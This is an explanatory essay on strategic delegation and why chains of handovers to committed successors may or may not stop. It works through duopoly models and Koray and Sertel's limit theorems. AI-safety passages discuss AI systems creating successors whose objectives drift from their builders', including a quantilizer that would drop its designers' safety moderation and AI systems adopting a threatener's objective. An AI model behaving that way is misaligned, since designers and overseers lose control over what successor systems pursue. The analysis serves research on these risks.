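# Would a committed successor want to delegate again? The regress of strategic handovers and what stops it

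## How an agent can gain by handing control to a committed successor

In game theory and economics, strategic delegation means giving someone else control of a decision in order to change what another party does. People more often delegate to someone because of their skill. *Strategic Delegation, Managerial Incentives, R&D Investments and Market Competition in Oligopoly* (Mitrokostas, 2004) lists both motives, hiring more skilled managers and changing a rival's behaviour. A strategic delegate need not be more skilled than the person who appoints it. It is useful because it will act differently from that person and the other side knows it.

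Economists call the agent that starts with control the principal. "First agent" suits a series of handovers better, since every later holder of control may also become a principal. The successor receives control and then acts on its own instructions or objective. An objective is whatever an agent tries to maximise, which can differ from what its builder wants. The counterpart is the other party in the contest, whose response the first agent hopes to change.

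A successor that takes control has its own counterparts to deal with. If the first agent gained by handing over control, the successor might gain by doing the same, and so might the agent after that. Whether this chain stops, and where, depends on why a single handover benefits the agent that makes it.

### Schelling's delegates

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain strength by giving up freedom of action. Suppose a seller would accept $16,000 for a house if there were no better offer, and a buyer would pay much more if pressed. A buyer who bargains in person can always raise the bid, and the seller knows it. Now suppose the buyer is a company whose directors send an agent authorized to pay at most $16,000. If the seller knows that the agent cannot exceed this limit and that the directors cannot meet again for several months,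 the seller must choose between $16,000 and no sale.

In that case the agent's instructions create the commitment, but a delegate's own interests can also do so. Schelling's example is car insurance. A driver who threatens to sue over an accident may well prefer to drop the matter, but an insurance company has to carry out such threats to protect its reputation in later cases, so its threat is more credible. A firm that passes the debts it is owed to a collection agency gains in another way, because the debtors can no longer reach the firm with pleas or threats. Schelling also mentioned the use of thugs to collect extortion money. He interpreted proposals at the time to give European governments nuclear weapons in the same way, since an enemy might think those governments more resolute than the United States in some contingencies. He concluded that it can be rational "to select irrational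 partners or agents".

Fershtman and Kalai (1997) named the two methods in *Unobserved Delegation*. As Mitrokostas summarises the distinction, in instructive delegation the first agent writes instructions that the delegate must follow. The house-buyer's agent is a successor of this sort, bound to a fixed rule of action. In incentive delegation, the first agent gives the delegate a scheme of rewards, so the successor has a different objective from the first agent and freely chooses whatever serves it best under that scheme.

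Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, give a simple example of incentive delegation. A proposer makes a low or a high offer, and a responder accepts or refuses it. If the responder accepts the low offer, the proposer gets $5 and the responder gets $1. If the responder accepts the high offer, the amounts are reversed, and if the responder refuses either offer, both get nothing. A responder who plays in person will accept the low offer because $1 is better than nothing, so the proposer makes the low offer. The responder could instead hire a delegate under a contract that the proposer can read and that pays the delegate only for refusing a low offer or accepting a high one. The proposer then does better with the high offer, so the delegate never has to refuse. The responder gets $5 instead of $1, and gains overall if the delegate's fee and the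 cost of hiring total less than $4.

The proposer, by contrast, gains nothing from a delegate in this game, because it already gets $5 and no outcome would give it more. Strategic delegation can help an agent only if the counterpart could respond in a way that the agent would prefer but cannot bring about by acting itself.

### From bargaining to markets

In the 1980s several economists applied the idea to the theory of the firm. Vickers (1985) pointed out in *Delegation and the theory of the firm* that when firms' profits depend on one another's actions, the firms that aim at maximum profit do not necessarily earn it. A monopolist may face a possible entrant that would profit only if the monopolist did not fight. Once the entrant has arrived, fighting costs the monopolist more than making room, so a monopolist known to care only about profit will make room, and the entrant comes in. If the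 monopolist's managers are known to put something else ahead of profit and would fight, the entrant stays out, and the monopolist earns more than it would under managers who cared only about profit.

Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987) and Sklivas (1987) studied firms whose owners set their managers' incentives before the managers compete. The owners care only about profit, but each pays their manager based on a mixture of profit and sales. Each manager knows the other's contract when choosing quantities or prices. Sklivas found that the firms do not behave as profit-maximisers. When firms compete in quantities, as Mitrokostas explains, an owner wants a manager who is more aggressive than a profit-maximiser, because the rival will then produce less. When they compete in prices, the owner wants a less aggressive one, because the rival will then charge more.

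### Two sellers

The quantity case yields a model small enough to carry through a whole chain of handovers. Two sellers offer the same good at the same unit cost, and each chooses how much to sell. Price minus unit cost, the margin on each unit, is 12 minus total output. If the sellers choose q₁ and q₂, the first earns

q₁ × (12 − q₁ − q₂),

and the second earns q₂ times the same margin.

To find the first seller's best choice, hold q₂ fixed. The two factors in the profit, q₁ and 12 − q₁ − q₂, add up to 12 − q₂ whatever q₁ may be, and a product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal. So the best response is

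q₁ = (12 − q₂) / 2.

Both sellers follow the same rule, in which each extra unit from the rival lowers a seller's best output by half a unit. In equilibrium each output is a best response to the other, which happens only when both sellers produce 4 units. Total output is then 8, the margin is 4, and each seller earns 16.

Now let the first seller, as first agent, appoint a successor that acts as if its unit cost were 3 lower than it is. A bonus of 3 on every unit sold would have the same effect. The counterpart sees the appointment, and then the successor and the counterpart choose their quantities at the same time. The successor maximises q₁ × (15 − q₁ − q₂), so by the same argument as before its best response is (15 − q₂) / 2, which is 1.5 units more than the first agent would sell against any given q₂. The counterpart's rule is still (12 − q₁) / 2. Putting the second rule into the first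 gives

q₁ = (15 − 6 + q₁/2) / 2 = 4.5 + q₁/4,

hence q₁ = 6 and q₂ = 3. Total output is 9 and the true margin is 3. The first agent's side earns 18 where it had earned 16, and the counterpart's profit falls from 16 to 9. The first agent counts only the 18. By its own objective, which credits it with 3 more per unit than the market pays, the successor makes 36.

The figure of 3 is the best the first agent can choose. Huck, Müller and Normann (2004), in *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, use a market of the same form with 60 in place of 12, and their formula for the outputs carries over. If the successor treats its cost as k lower than it is, it sells (12 + 2k)/3 and the counterpart sells (12 − k)/3. The first agent's profit is then

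16 + 4k/3 − 2k²/9,

which rises until k = 3 and falls after that. At k = 6 the whole gain has gone, and a still more aggressive successor leaves the first agent worse off than if it had never delegated.

No other kind of successor could bring in more than 18. The counterpart will play its best response to whatever the successor does, so, as Huck and colleagues note, the first agent can at most pick its favourite point on the counterpart's response rule. With q₂ = (12 − q₁)/2, the margin is also (12 − q₁)/2, and profit is q₁(12 − q₁)/2, which is largest at q₁ = 6. Economists call this the Stackelberg outcome, after Heinrich von Stackelberg's model of a market in which one firm moves first and the other follows. Delegation gives the first agent the leader's profit even though nobody chooses a quantity early.

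Instructive delegation reaches the same outcome more directly. A successor under a binding order to sell 6 also induces the counterpart to sell 3. The two successors behave differently only if the counterpart sells some other amount. If it sold 4, the instructed successor would still sell 6, while the one with the altered objective would cut back to 5.5. The second successor makes its own choices, which matters once those choices include handing control on again.

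### What the gain requires

The extra profit comes entirely from the counterpart cutting its sales from 4 units to 3. Suppose the first agent appoints the aggressive successor in secret, and the counterpart, expecting to face an ordinary seller, stays at 4. The successor sells 5.5, the margin drops to 2.5, and the first agent earns 13.75, less than the 16 it would have made by selling for itself. So the counterpart has to see the successor and know what it will do. Koçkesen and Ok report that almost all applications of the theory assume contracts that outsiders can observe, but they argue that unobserved contracts can sometimes serve as commitments too.

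The counterpart must also believe that the first agent will not take control back. Once the counterpart has settled on 3 units, the first agent's best response is 4.5, which would earn it 20.25. It would therefore like to appoint the successor, wait for the counterpart to settle on 3, and then dismiss the successor. A counterpart that expects this will ignore the appointment and sell 4. The first agent cannot solve the problem by announcing that it will sell 6 itself, because it would face the same temptation to switch to 4.5 and the counterpart would not believe it. Koçkesen and Ok therefore assume that the first agent and its delegate cannot renegotiate their contract once play has begun.

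Real arrangements often fall short of that. Schelling considered a buyer who bets a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise. The bet then only changes whom the seller bargains with. It binds the buyer to the extent that the third party is hard to reach or has nothing to gain from giving way. Likewise, if the counterpart can buy off a successor, or persuade the first agent to recall it, the counterpart has less reason to back down.

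Finally, the counterpart must be free to adjust and must actually do so. Schelling's buyer with the $16,000 limit wins only if the seller has not already made a binding commitment to $19,000. If both have bound themselves, there is no sale. In the two-seller model, if the counterpart had visibly bound itself to sell 6 before the first agent acted, the first agent could do no better than sell 3 and earn 9, with or without a successor. If both sides can appoint successors, neither can count on the profit of 18.

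### Successors for AI systems

The *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing catastrophic conflict between powerful AI systems, raises the possibility that such systems could make credible commitments by deploying subagents "bound to auditable instructions". This is instructive delegation, with a program in place of the house-buyer's agent. The audit would let a counterpart see what the subagent will do. The system that deployed the subagent would also have to be unable to undo the binding, or the counterpart would have the same reason for doubt as a seller who expects the buyer to dismiss the agent.

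The Center on Long-Term Risk also counts a change to an agent's values as a commitment, so incentive delegation counts too. One of the Center's main examples is the surrogate goal. An agent designs a successor that cares about some new goal slightly more than about the agent's original one, in the hope that anyone who wants to threaten the successor will target the new goal. If the threat is carried out, the original goal is unharmed. The successor should concede exactly as often as before, so that the threatener loses nothing by the change. A surrogate goal is meant to be a "safe Pareto improvement", a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. The aggressive seller is different because it gains 2 by making its counterpart 7 worse off.

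Auditing takes time, however. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource, but can verify the other's demand only after a delay. Both may lock in 60% before either sees what the other has done, and the two demands cannot both be met. Each system could try to avoid this by building a successor that drops its demand if it discovers an incompatible one. But a counterpart that knew this could exploit it by demanding more, so each system might still choose the successor that never backs down.

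## The regress argument, premise by premise

The successor that sells 6 units chooses its quantity at the same moment as its counterpart, so it has no special influence over the counterpart's choice. It sells 6 because that is its best response to the counterpart's 3. No seller in its position could do better by the first agent's objective, but by the successor's own objective this is an ordinary equilibrium between two sellers, like the one at 4 units each that the first agent wanted to escape. The successor would score higher if the counterpart cut back further, and it could bring that about as the first agent did, by appointing someone even more aggressive.

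Redelegation is the step in which a successor hands control to a further successor. One side's handovers form a chain, and each handover is a link.

Writers on AI safety found this problem when considering decoys for threats, such as surrogate goals. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, imagined a system that cares about human values but also regards a harmless event, a certain string of characters appearing on paper, as the worst thing that could happen. He argued that the decoy would not last. The string matters only because the system's objective mentions it, so a system that understood this would leave the decoy out of its successor's objective.

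In Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Alice fears for her life, so she gives herself a decoy, an even stronger aversion to the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. But once she has this aversion, a threat to make such a sphere is as terrible to her as a threat to kill her used to be. She may therefore want to "apply the same trick again" with another decoy.

Alice changes herself instead of building another agent, but her case still counts as a handover. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) explain why in *Robust Delegation*. An agent that is part of the world it acts on can treat its future self as another part of that world, so building a successor that shares its goals and keeping its own goals the same over time are much the same task. In both cases, the agent tries to produce a faithful successor,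 one with the same objective as its builder, whereas Alice deliberately produces an unfaithful one.

### The argument

In full, the regress argument runs as follows.

1. The handover paid. By its own objective, the first agent did better by giving control to a visibly committed successor than it would have done by acting itself.
2. The successor is itself a strategic agent, with an objective and a choice about how to pursue it.
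3. The successor faces a counterpart that responds to whoever holds control.
4. The successor can build a further successor, in full view of the counterpart and with no power to take control back.
5. Therefore the successor, by its own objective, also gains from a handover.

If the conclusion is true, the next successor is also a strategic agent with a counterpart and the means to build a successor, and the same reasoning applies to it. The premises don't depend on how many handovers have already happened, so they give no reason for the chain to end.

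This argument has a gap, because the handover served the first agent's objective, while the conclusion is about the successor's objective, and incentive delegation works by making the two differ. In Koçkesen and Ok's bargaining game, for example, the responder hires a delegate whose contract pays the same fee for refusing a low offer as for accepting a high one, so the delegate can collect the full fee whatever the proposer does. Even if the delegate is a good strategist, faces a responsive counterpart and has a friend who could take over the job, it has no reason to pass the job on, because no change in the proposer's behaviour would make it better off.

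So the argument also needs the premise that the counterpart could respond in a way the successor would prefer, and that a further successor could bring this about although the successor itself cannot. Whether this is true depends on the objective the first agent chose, but in quantity competition it usually is. In *Limit theorems for recursive delegation equilibria*, Koray and Sertel (2022) studied two identical sellers in a market like the one used here and allowed delegates to appoint delegates. They showed that if delegation costs nothing, each side has an incentive to lengthen its chain of delegates.

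### Where the chain could stop

The chain can end only if one of the premises is false. Instructive delegation makes one false by producing a successor that isn't a strategic agent in the relevant sense. A seller under a binding order to sell 6 units does not compare outcomes, so it has no reason to hand control on in pursuit of a better one. The first agent loses flexibility, since the order stands even if the counterpart does something unexpected.

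A successor that compares outcomes may still prefer to keep control, which would make the added premise false. The responder's delegate, for example, already gets everything it wants. Another successor might object to redelegation itself, which is roughly Baumann's answer to the regress. Alice could come to value keeping her new objective for its own sake. She could still change herself again but would not want to. Baumann concedes that it is unclear how to build such a commitment into an agent.

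The first agent could instead replace an open successor, which can redelegate, with a closed one, which visibly cannot. The counterpart has to be able to see the difference, because its response depends on whom it expects to face. Baumann has a reservation about this method too, because an agent that can never change its objective is stuck with it even if a good reason to change it turns up later. The effort and time needed to build another successor can have a similar effect without deliberate design. A successor may be free to build another but find that the effort outweighs the gain, or that the counterpart will have chosen before the new successor is ready.

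The premise about the counterpart can fail in several ways. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes agents that choose purely by expected consequences as both "bullies" and "cowards". They make threats whenever threats are likely to work, and they give way to commitments that others have already made. Among such agents, committing first brings a large advantage. A commitment counts as first if the other party learns of it before making its own choice, and the time at which it was made matters little.

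A second handover, like the first, benefits the successor only while the counterpart's choice is still open. Suppose the counterpart in the two-seller model has already settled on 3 units. The successor can then do no better than sell 6 itself, and any further successor with a different objective would sell some other amount and lower the score. A counterpart that expects a string of handovers may also decline to adjust to each new successor.

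The remaining premise is that the handover was profitable. The first agent's profit rose from 16 to 18 because its successor kept control and sold 6 units. If the successor is going to delegate again, the first agent has to judge the handover by the outcome at the end of the chain, which may not raise its profit at all. If it foresaw a bad enough outcome, it would not delegate in the first place.

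### Three links in the two-seller model

Suppose only the first agent's side can build successors, at no cost, and each successor is open. Suppose also that each builder chooses its successor as if that successor would be the last. The counterpart sees which agent ends up in control and responds to that agent. The figures below are new calculations from the two-seller model, not results from a published study.

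Let b be the bonus that the agent in control attaches to each unit sold, on top of the true margin. The first agent has b = 0, and its successor has b = 3. If the agent in control chooses its own quantity, it sells (12 + 2b)/3 units.

If it redelegates instead, it can pick whichever point it likes best on the counterpart's response rule, q₂ = (12 − q₁)/2. Its score at each such point is

q₁ × (12 + b − q₁ − q₂) = q₁ × (12 + 2b − q₁) / 2.

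As before, the product is largest when its two factors are equal, at q₁ = 6 + b. This is always more than the agent would sell by itself. To get there it needs a successor whose own bonus, b′, satisfies (12 + 2b′)/3 = 6 + b, which gives

b′ = 3 + 1.5b.

For the first agent, with b = 0, this gives the familiar bonus of 3 and the rise in profit from 16 to 18.

The first successor, with b = 3, would score 6 × (15 − 9) = 36 by selling for itself. It prefers an output of 9, so it builds a second successor with a bonus of 7.5. The counterpart cuts back to 1.5 units, and the first successor now scores 9 × (15 − 10.5) = 40.5, a gain of 4.5. But the true margin drops to 1.5, so the first agent's profit is 9 × 1.5 = 13.5.

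The second successor, with b = 7.5, would score 9 × (19.5 − 10.5) = 81 without delegating. The formula gives a target of 13.5 units, but the counterpart stops selling once its rival sells 12, so any units beyond that would only lower the price. The second successor therefore aims for 12 and builds a third successor with a bonus of 12. It scores 12 × (19.5 − 12) = 90, a gain of 9. The true margin is now zero, so the first agent earns nothing.

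| Agent that chooses the quantity | Its bonus per unit | Outputs | First agent's profit | Counterpart's profit | Builder's score, before and after the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0 | 4 and 4 | 16 | 16 | no link yet |
| First successor | 3 | 6 and 3 | 18 | 9 | 16 to 18 |
| Second successor | 7.5 | 9 and 1.5 | 13.5 | 2.25 | 36 to 40.5 |
| Third successor | 12 | 12 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 81 to 90 |

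The third successor would gain nothing by adding a fourth link. It already sells its preferred quantity, 12 units, and its rival sells none, so another handover could not change the rival's response. Control has therefore reached a stable state, meaning that whoever holds it chooses to keep the arrangement. In this state, the first agent's side has the whole market but makes no money.

A successor with an altered objective gains about as much, proportionally, from redelegating as the first agent did. An agent with bonus b scores 4(6 + b)²/9 if it sells for itself and (6 + b)²/2 if it redelegates. The second score is exactly one eighth larger for any b, as long as the counterpart is still selling something afterwards. The first handover therefore raises the score from 16 to 18, and the second raises it from 36 to 40.5. The third adds slightly less than an eighth, 9 on a base of 81, because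 the counterpart leaves the market before the second successor reaches its preferred output.

### The successor's gain and the first agent's gain

In this market, the successor wants to delegate again, but the first agent does not want it to. The regress argument supports only the claim about the successor. Each link in the chain makes its builder better off, but the builders judge outcomes by different objectives, so more delegation need not be better for the side as a whole.

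The difference at the second link comes from the first successor's score, which is the true profit plus 3 for every unit sold. When output goes from 6 to 9, the bonus part rises from 18 to 27 and the true profit falls from 18 to 13.5. The first successor counts both changes and gains 4.5, while the first agent counts only the true profit and loses 4.5, which leaves it with less than the 16 it would have made with no delegation.

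The first agent gave its successor the belief that a unit sold is worth 3 more than the market pays, or a bonus to the same effect, because of how the counterpart would respond. The first agent never held that belief itself. The successor doesn't share the first agent's purpose. It treats the extra 3 as part of what a sale is worth, and will give up true profit to get more of it.

MIRI makes a related point about the quantilizer, a proposed AI design that avoids extreme actions by choosing at random among the more promising actions in a set its designers trust. The designers want this moderation for safety, but a quantilizer has no particular reason to build it into the agents it makes.

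What happened to the first agent then happens to the first successor. After the third link, when output reaches 12, the first successor's score is 12 × (15 − 12) = 36, the same as if it had never redelegated, so the third link has cancelled its whole gain. Only the second successor keeps its gain, because its own successor has no reason to hand control on.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, give an example that separates the two claims without any market. One AI system cares only about making paperclips and another only about making thumbtacks. So that they can trust each other, both change their objectives to weight the two products equally, and each expects this to produce more of its original product. They then meet a powerful third system that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war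 unless they adopt its objective. They accept because, by their mixed objective, peace would yield enough extra thumbtacks to make up for losing every paperclip. The system that originally wanted only paperclips has then agreed to both changes and now wants there to be no paperclips.

In that story, the paperclip system makes the second change to concede to a threat, whereas the aggressive seller redelegates to exploit a rival that yields. In both cases, the agent judged the second change by the objective that the first change had given it. Miller and his co-authors suggest that the paperclip system should have accepted the first change only if it also acquired an aversion to any later change that would be worse by its original objective.

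The interests of the first agent and the successor do not always conflict. Suppose Alice, now averse to platinum spheres, protects herself by adopting a third, equally meaningless aversion. This is fine by the standards of the original Alice, who cared about staying alive, because the threats still target something harmless. If she instead got rid of the aversion to spheres, as Baumann thinks she might, extortioners would go back to threatening her life. Either step could benefit the successor by its own objective, but only removing the aversion to spheres would undo what the original Alice set out to achieve.

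### When everyone knows which link is the last

The drop from 18 to 0 happened because the first agent and the first successor each wrongly expected the successor they built to keep control. Suppose instead the first agent knows that its successor will build exactly one more successor, which will be closed. The first agent can then take that second successor into account when choosing the first successor's bonus, b.

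A builder with bonus b brings about an output of 6 + b if its own successor keeps control. The counterpart's response then leaves a true margin of (6 − b)/2, and the first agent earns

(6 + b)(6 − b) / 2 = 18 − b²/2.

With a bonus of 3 this comes to 13.5, as before. The best choice is b = 0, because any bonus, positive or negative, subtracts from 18. The first agent should therefore build a faithful successor, one that cares only about true profit. The faithful successor then faces the same problem the first agent would have faced with a single link, and solves it the same way, by building a seller with a bonus of 3. The outputs are 6 and 3, and the first agent earns 18. The extra link adds nothing, and if links cost anything, the first agent would rather have built the final seller itself.

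The same holds for a known chain of any length. The agent that builds the last successor brings about an output of 6 plus its own bonus. An agent one step earlier with bonus b wants an output of 6 + b, so it should give its successor the same bonus. The same reasoning applies to each earlier agent, back to the first, whose bonus is zero. Every successor is therefore faithful except the last, which carries all of the distortion.

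An agent needs an altered objective only if it moves at the same time as its counterpart. If it can make a visible and binding choice first, it can already pick the response it likes best. *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* finds a similar pattern in markets where rival firms choose their quantities one after another. The first firm does not delegate, but every later firm does, and owners set higher incentive rates for managers who move later. The firms are rivals moving in turn, whereas the agents in a chain of handovers take control in turn on the same side. In both cases, an agent can act on its true objective if others will see its choice and respond to it.

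*Limit theorems for recursive delegation equilibria* contains a further parallel, a market in which both sellers have chains of delegates. As the chains grow longer, the objective that each original owner gives its first delegate gets steadily closer to true profit, and the distortion moves further down the chain.

Foresight by later agents can limit the damage but not undo it. Suppose the first agent builds a successor with a bonus of 3, believing that the successor will keep control, while the successor knows exactly how many links will follow. The successor wants an output of 9 and gets it by passing on its own bonus unchanged. The only further distortion comes from the builder of the last link. The first agent's profit is then 13.5 whether one more link follows or twenty. Its profit falls to zero only if the first successor also misjudges which link is the last. If a chain has no last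 link, agents have nothing to reason backwards from, so they cannot use this calculation to decide what to build.

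## What happens when both sides keep delegating

Suppose now that both sellers appoint a successor at the same time. In equilibrium, each successor has a bonus of 2.4 per unit and sells 4.8 units, which leaves a true margin of 2.4 and a profit of 11.52 for each first agent. The sellers are in a prisoner's dilemma, since each earns more by delegating regardless of what the other does, yet each would earn 16 if neither delegated.

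The two successors then face each other in the same kind of market, and either of them could hand control on.

### Koray and Sertel's theorems

Koray and Sertel first wrote up their study of this regress in 1989, but it did not appear in a journal until 2022, after Sertel's death. They proved that there is an incentive to lengthen the chains and that the first successor's objective drifts towards true profit. They also proved that as the chains grow without limit, total output rises steadily towards the socially efficient level, at which the price equals the cost of producing a unit.

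The incentive to add a link depends on what the rival does. Sanver (2022), summarizing Koray and Sertel's result in *Well-designed incentive schemes*, describes a market with k links on each side as unstable because it creates an incentive to extend the chain to k + 1. Neither that summary nor Koray and Sertel's abstract specifies whether the rival's chain stays the same length.

In the two-seller model, suppose both successors have bonuses of 2.4. If both keep control, each scores 4.8 × 4.8 = 23.04 by its own objective. If only one redelegates, it can pick its favourite point on the other's response rule, (14.4 − q)/2. It chooses 7.2 units and scores 25.92, one eighth more than if both keep control. If both redelegate, each scores only 16.59. Each successor therefore has an incentive to redelegate when the rival's decision is held fixed, but both lose if both do so. This is the same dilemma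 the first agents faced, with every score 1.44 times as large.

Again, a successor's gain does not mean that the first agent gains too. When only one of these successors redelegates, the profit of the first agent on its side falls from 11.52 to 8.64. Whether a first agent can gain from a longer chain than its rival's depends on when the extra link is added.

### Working backwards from the last link

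To see where the limit results come from, suppose both sides have n links and everyone knows this. At each step, the two agents in control publicly choose their successors at the same time, and at the end the two final sellers choose quantities. The derivation and figures below are new calculations from the two-seller model, but they reproduce the pattern Koray and Sertel proved.

Let m be the true margin, 12 minus total output. An agent with bonus b treats each unit as worth m + b. The final seller's best-response rule can then be written very simply, as

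q = m + b.

Now go back one step, to the agent that builds the final seller. The rival's final seller has a bonus that this agent cannot affect, and it responds to each extra unit by selling half a unit less. Selling one more unit therefore lowers the margin by only half. The agent gains m + b on the extra unit and loses half of q on the rest of its sales, so it wants to expand until these are equal, which happens at

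q = 2(m + b).

The same calculation works one step further back, except that the rival's side now follows the rule q = 2(m + b) as well. Solving that rule for the rival's output shows that the rival's side gives up two thirds of a unit for each extra unit it faces. The margin then falls by only a third, and the agent wants q = 3(m + b). With one more link to come the rival's side gives up three quarters of a unit, and so on. An agent with n links still ahead of it wants

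q = (n + 1)(m + b).

The first agents have no bonus, so each side's output is (n + 1)m. Since m is what remains of 12 after both sides have sold, m = 12 − 2(n + 1)m, which gives

m = 12 / (2n + 3).

Each side therefore sells 12(n + 1)/(2n + 3) units, and each first agent earns 144(n + 1)/(2n + 3)².

The same rule gives the first successor's bonus, b. That successor has n − 1 links ahead of it, so it will bring about an output of n(m + b). The first agent wants an output of (n + 1)m. These are equal when b = m/n = 12/(n(2n + 3)).

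| Links on each side | Output of each side | Profit of each first agent | Bonus of the first successor | Bonus of the final seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 | none | none |
| 1 | 4.8 | 11.52 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 5.14 | 8.82 | 0.86 | 3.43 |
| 3 | 5.33 | 7.11 | 0.44 | 4 |
| No limit | towards 6 | towards 0 | towards 0 | towards 6 |

### Why profits disappear while first successors become more faithful

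When only one side could delegate, the first agent earned 18 however long the chain was, provided its length was known. When both sides delegate, the first agents' profits shrink towards zero as the chains get longer, even though each of them knows exactly how many links will follow and chooses as well as it can.

This happens because, with more links to come, each agent expects the other side to cut back further in response to any expansion. Each therefore thinks that expanding will lower the price very little. But both agents make this calculation at the same time, so both expand and the price falls.

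Most of the first agents' losses come from the early links. The first link lowers each first agent's earnings by 4.48, the second by 2.70 and the third by 1.71. After ten links on each side, a first agent still earns about 3.

The first successor's bonus shrinks as the chain gets longer because the later links will add most of the extra output. With one link each, the first agent wants an output of twice the margin. A faithful successor would have to choose its quantity directly and would sell an amount equal to the margin, so the bonus has to make up the whole difference. With three links each, the first agent wants four times the margin, but a faithful successor with two links ahead of it would already aim for three times, so a small bonus is enough.

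In a three-link chain, the successive bonuses are 0.44, 1.33 and 4. When only one side delegated, every successor except the last was exactly faithful, because the counterpart had a single response rule and every builder therefore faced the same trade-off. But when both sides have chains, an earlier builder expects the rival to retreat more than its successor will expect, so it wants somewhat more output than a faithful successor would aim for.

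In a long chain, the final seller, which sets the quantity, would value each unit at nearly 6 more than the market pays. But the first successor would be almost identical to its builder, so an observer who examined only that successor might conclude that there was hardly any strategic delegation.

The first agents do much worse if nobody foresees the next link. Suppose both first agents build successors with a bonus of 2.4, expecting them to keep control, and both successors then redelegate, expecting the same of their own successors. Each side sells 5.76 units and each first agent earns 2.76, compared with 8.82 when everyone knows there will be two links. If both sides unexpectedly delegated once more in this way, total output would reach 13.8 units. Both sides would then sell at a loss, because the price falls below unit cost when total output exceeds 12 units.

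### What the consumers gain

Buyers gain all that the sellers lose, and more. With no delegation, buyers as a group get goods worth 32 more to them than they pay. This surplus rises to 46.08 with one link on each side and approaches 72 as the chains lengthen, while the sellers' combined profit falls from 32 towards zero. In the limit, buyers gain 8 more than sellers lose. This difference comes from the last 4 units, which are worth more to buyers than they cost to make but which nobody sells when the sellers act for themselves.

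Koray and Sertel thought regulators might be able to use this. Under their pretend-but-perform rule, a regulator who does not know the firms' costs lets each firm declare any cost, then requires it to produce what a firm with that cost would produce. Declaring a cost 2.4 below the true one has the same effect as appointing a successor with a bonus of 2.4, so they suggested that enough rounds of this could bring the market as close as desired to the efficient outcome.

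Allaz and Vila (1993), in *Cournot Competition, Forward Markets and Efficiency*, found the same erosion of profit in a market without delegates. In their model, two sellers compete in quantities, but before production they can trade on a forward market, agreeing now to deliver goods later. Both sell forward, which leaves them worse off and consumers better off. As the number of trading rounds grows without limit, the outcome approaches the competitive one.

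The likeness is exact in the two-seller model. A seller who has already sold 2.4 units forward loses nothing on those units when the price drops, so it has less reason to restrict output. Its best response to the rival's output q becomes (14.4 − q)/2, the same as for a successor with a bonus of 2.4. With three rounds of trading, each seller sells 1.33 units forward per round, and the resulting total of 4 makes it behave just like the final seller in a three-link chain.

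Here each seller acts as its own successor. Its true objective is always to make money, but each forward sale changes what it will want to do in the next round. A side can therefore go through the whole regress without building another agent, as long as its commitments are visible and change its later incentives.

### Other demand curves and other products

Koray and Sertel's proof covers straight-line demand. With a straight line, a rival cuts its output by the same fraction of a unit for each extra unit it faces, whatever the outputs are, and the sequence of a half, two thirds and three quarters depends on that. With curved demand, the fraction can vary with output. Saglam (2022), in *Pretend-But-Perform Regulation of a Duopoly under Three Competition Modes*, calls it an open problem whether the results extend to nonlinear markets.

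Saglam's simulations address a small part of that problem, a single round of pretend-but-perform regulation in a market where demand is uncertain and each firm's costs rise more than in proportion to its output. When the firms competed in quantities, they understated their costs. Industry profit fell and consumers gained more than the firms lost, as in the simpler market. The direction of these first-round effects therefore does not depend on constant unit costs, but one round does not show where a long chain would end.

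The complete loss of profit also depends on the two sellers offering the same good. Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, use a small example in which the goods can differ. Production costs nothing, and if the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the first sells

1 − p₁ + z p₂

units. The number z measures how readily buyers switch between the two goods. At z = 0 each seller has a separate market, and as z approaches 1 the goods become nearly interchangeable.

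When z = 1/2 and the sellers compete in quantities, each charges 0.80 and earns 0.480 if neither delegates. Suppose instead that both delegate to successors that treat their unit cost as lower than it is. Repeating the backward calculation for this market gives each side a profit of 0.465 with one link on each side and 0.464 with two. Further links change almost nothing, so even an endless chain lowers each first agent's profit by only about 3% from its level without delegation.

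The difference comes from how much output a rival gives up. When the goods are identical, it gives up half a unit for each unit the other side adds, and this fraction rises to two thirds, then three quarters, and approaches one as more links lie ahead. When z = 1/2, the fraction starts at a quarter and never rises above 0.27. A first agent then has nearly the same opportunity as its successor, so the extra links add little aggression.

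### When the sides compete in prices

Sellers who compete on price want less aggressive successors, for example ones that treat the seller's unit cost as higher than it is. When both sides build such successors, both can gain.

The table compares sellers who set prices with sellers who set quantities, using the same example with z = 1/2. In both cases, each builder can change its successor's objective only by shifting the unit cost the successor perceives, and everyone knows how many links there will be. These calculations are also new.

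| Links on each side | Price when sellers set prices | Each first agent's profit | Price when sellers set quantities | Each first agent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.800 | 0.480 |
| 1 | 0.727 | 0.463 | 0.737 | 0.465 |
| 2 | 0.732 | 0.464 | 0.732 | 0.464 |
| 3 | 0.732 | 0.464 | 0.732 | 0.464 |

As chains of delegation grow longer, prices rise among price-setters and fall among quantity-setters, approaching the same level. Delegation raises price-setters' profits at buyers' expense, while buyers gain and profits fall when sellers set quantities. In both cases, the first successor becomes more faithful as the chain grows. Among price-setters, its cost is overstated by 0.09 with one link on each side and by less than 0.01 with two.

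Miller and Pazgal proved a stronger equivalence for a single link. In their model, each owner bases the manager's pay on a mix of the firm's own profit and the rival's. Owners give the rival's profit a positive weight when firms set prices and a negative one when they set quantities. With z = 1/2, the weights are 1/3 and −1/5, and the price is 0.75 in both cases. This price differs from 0.727 and 0.737 because a stake in the rival's profit changes how strongly a manager reacts to the rival, as well as how aggressive the manager is overall. The outcome of a chain therefore depends partly on which objectives a builder can give.

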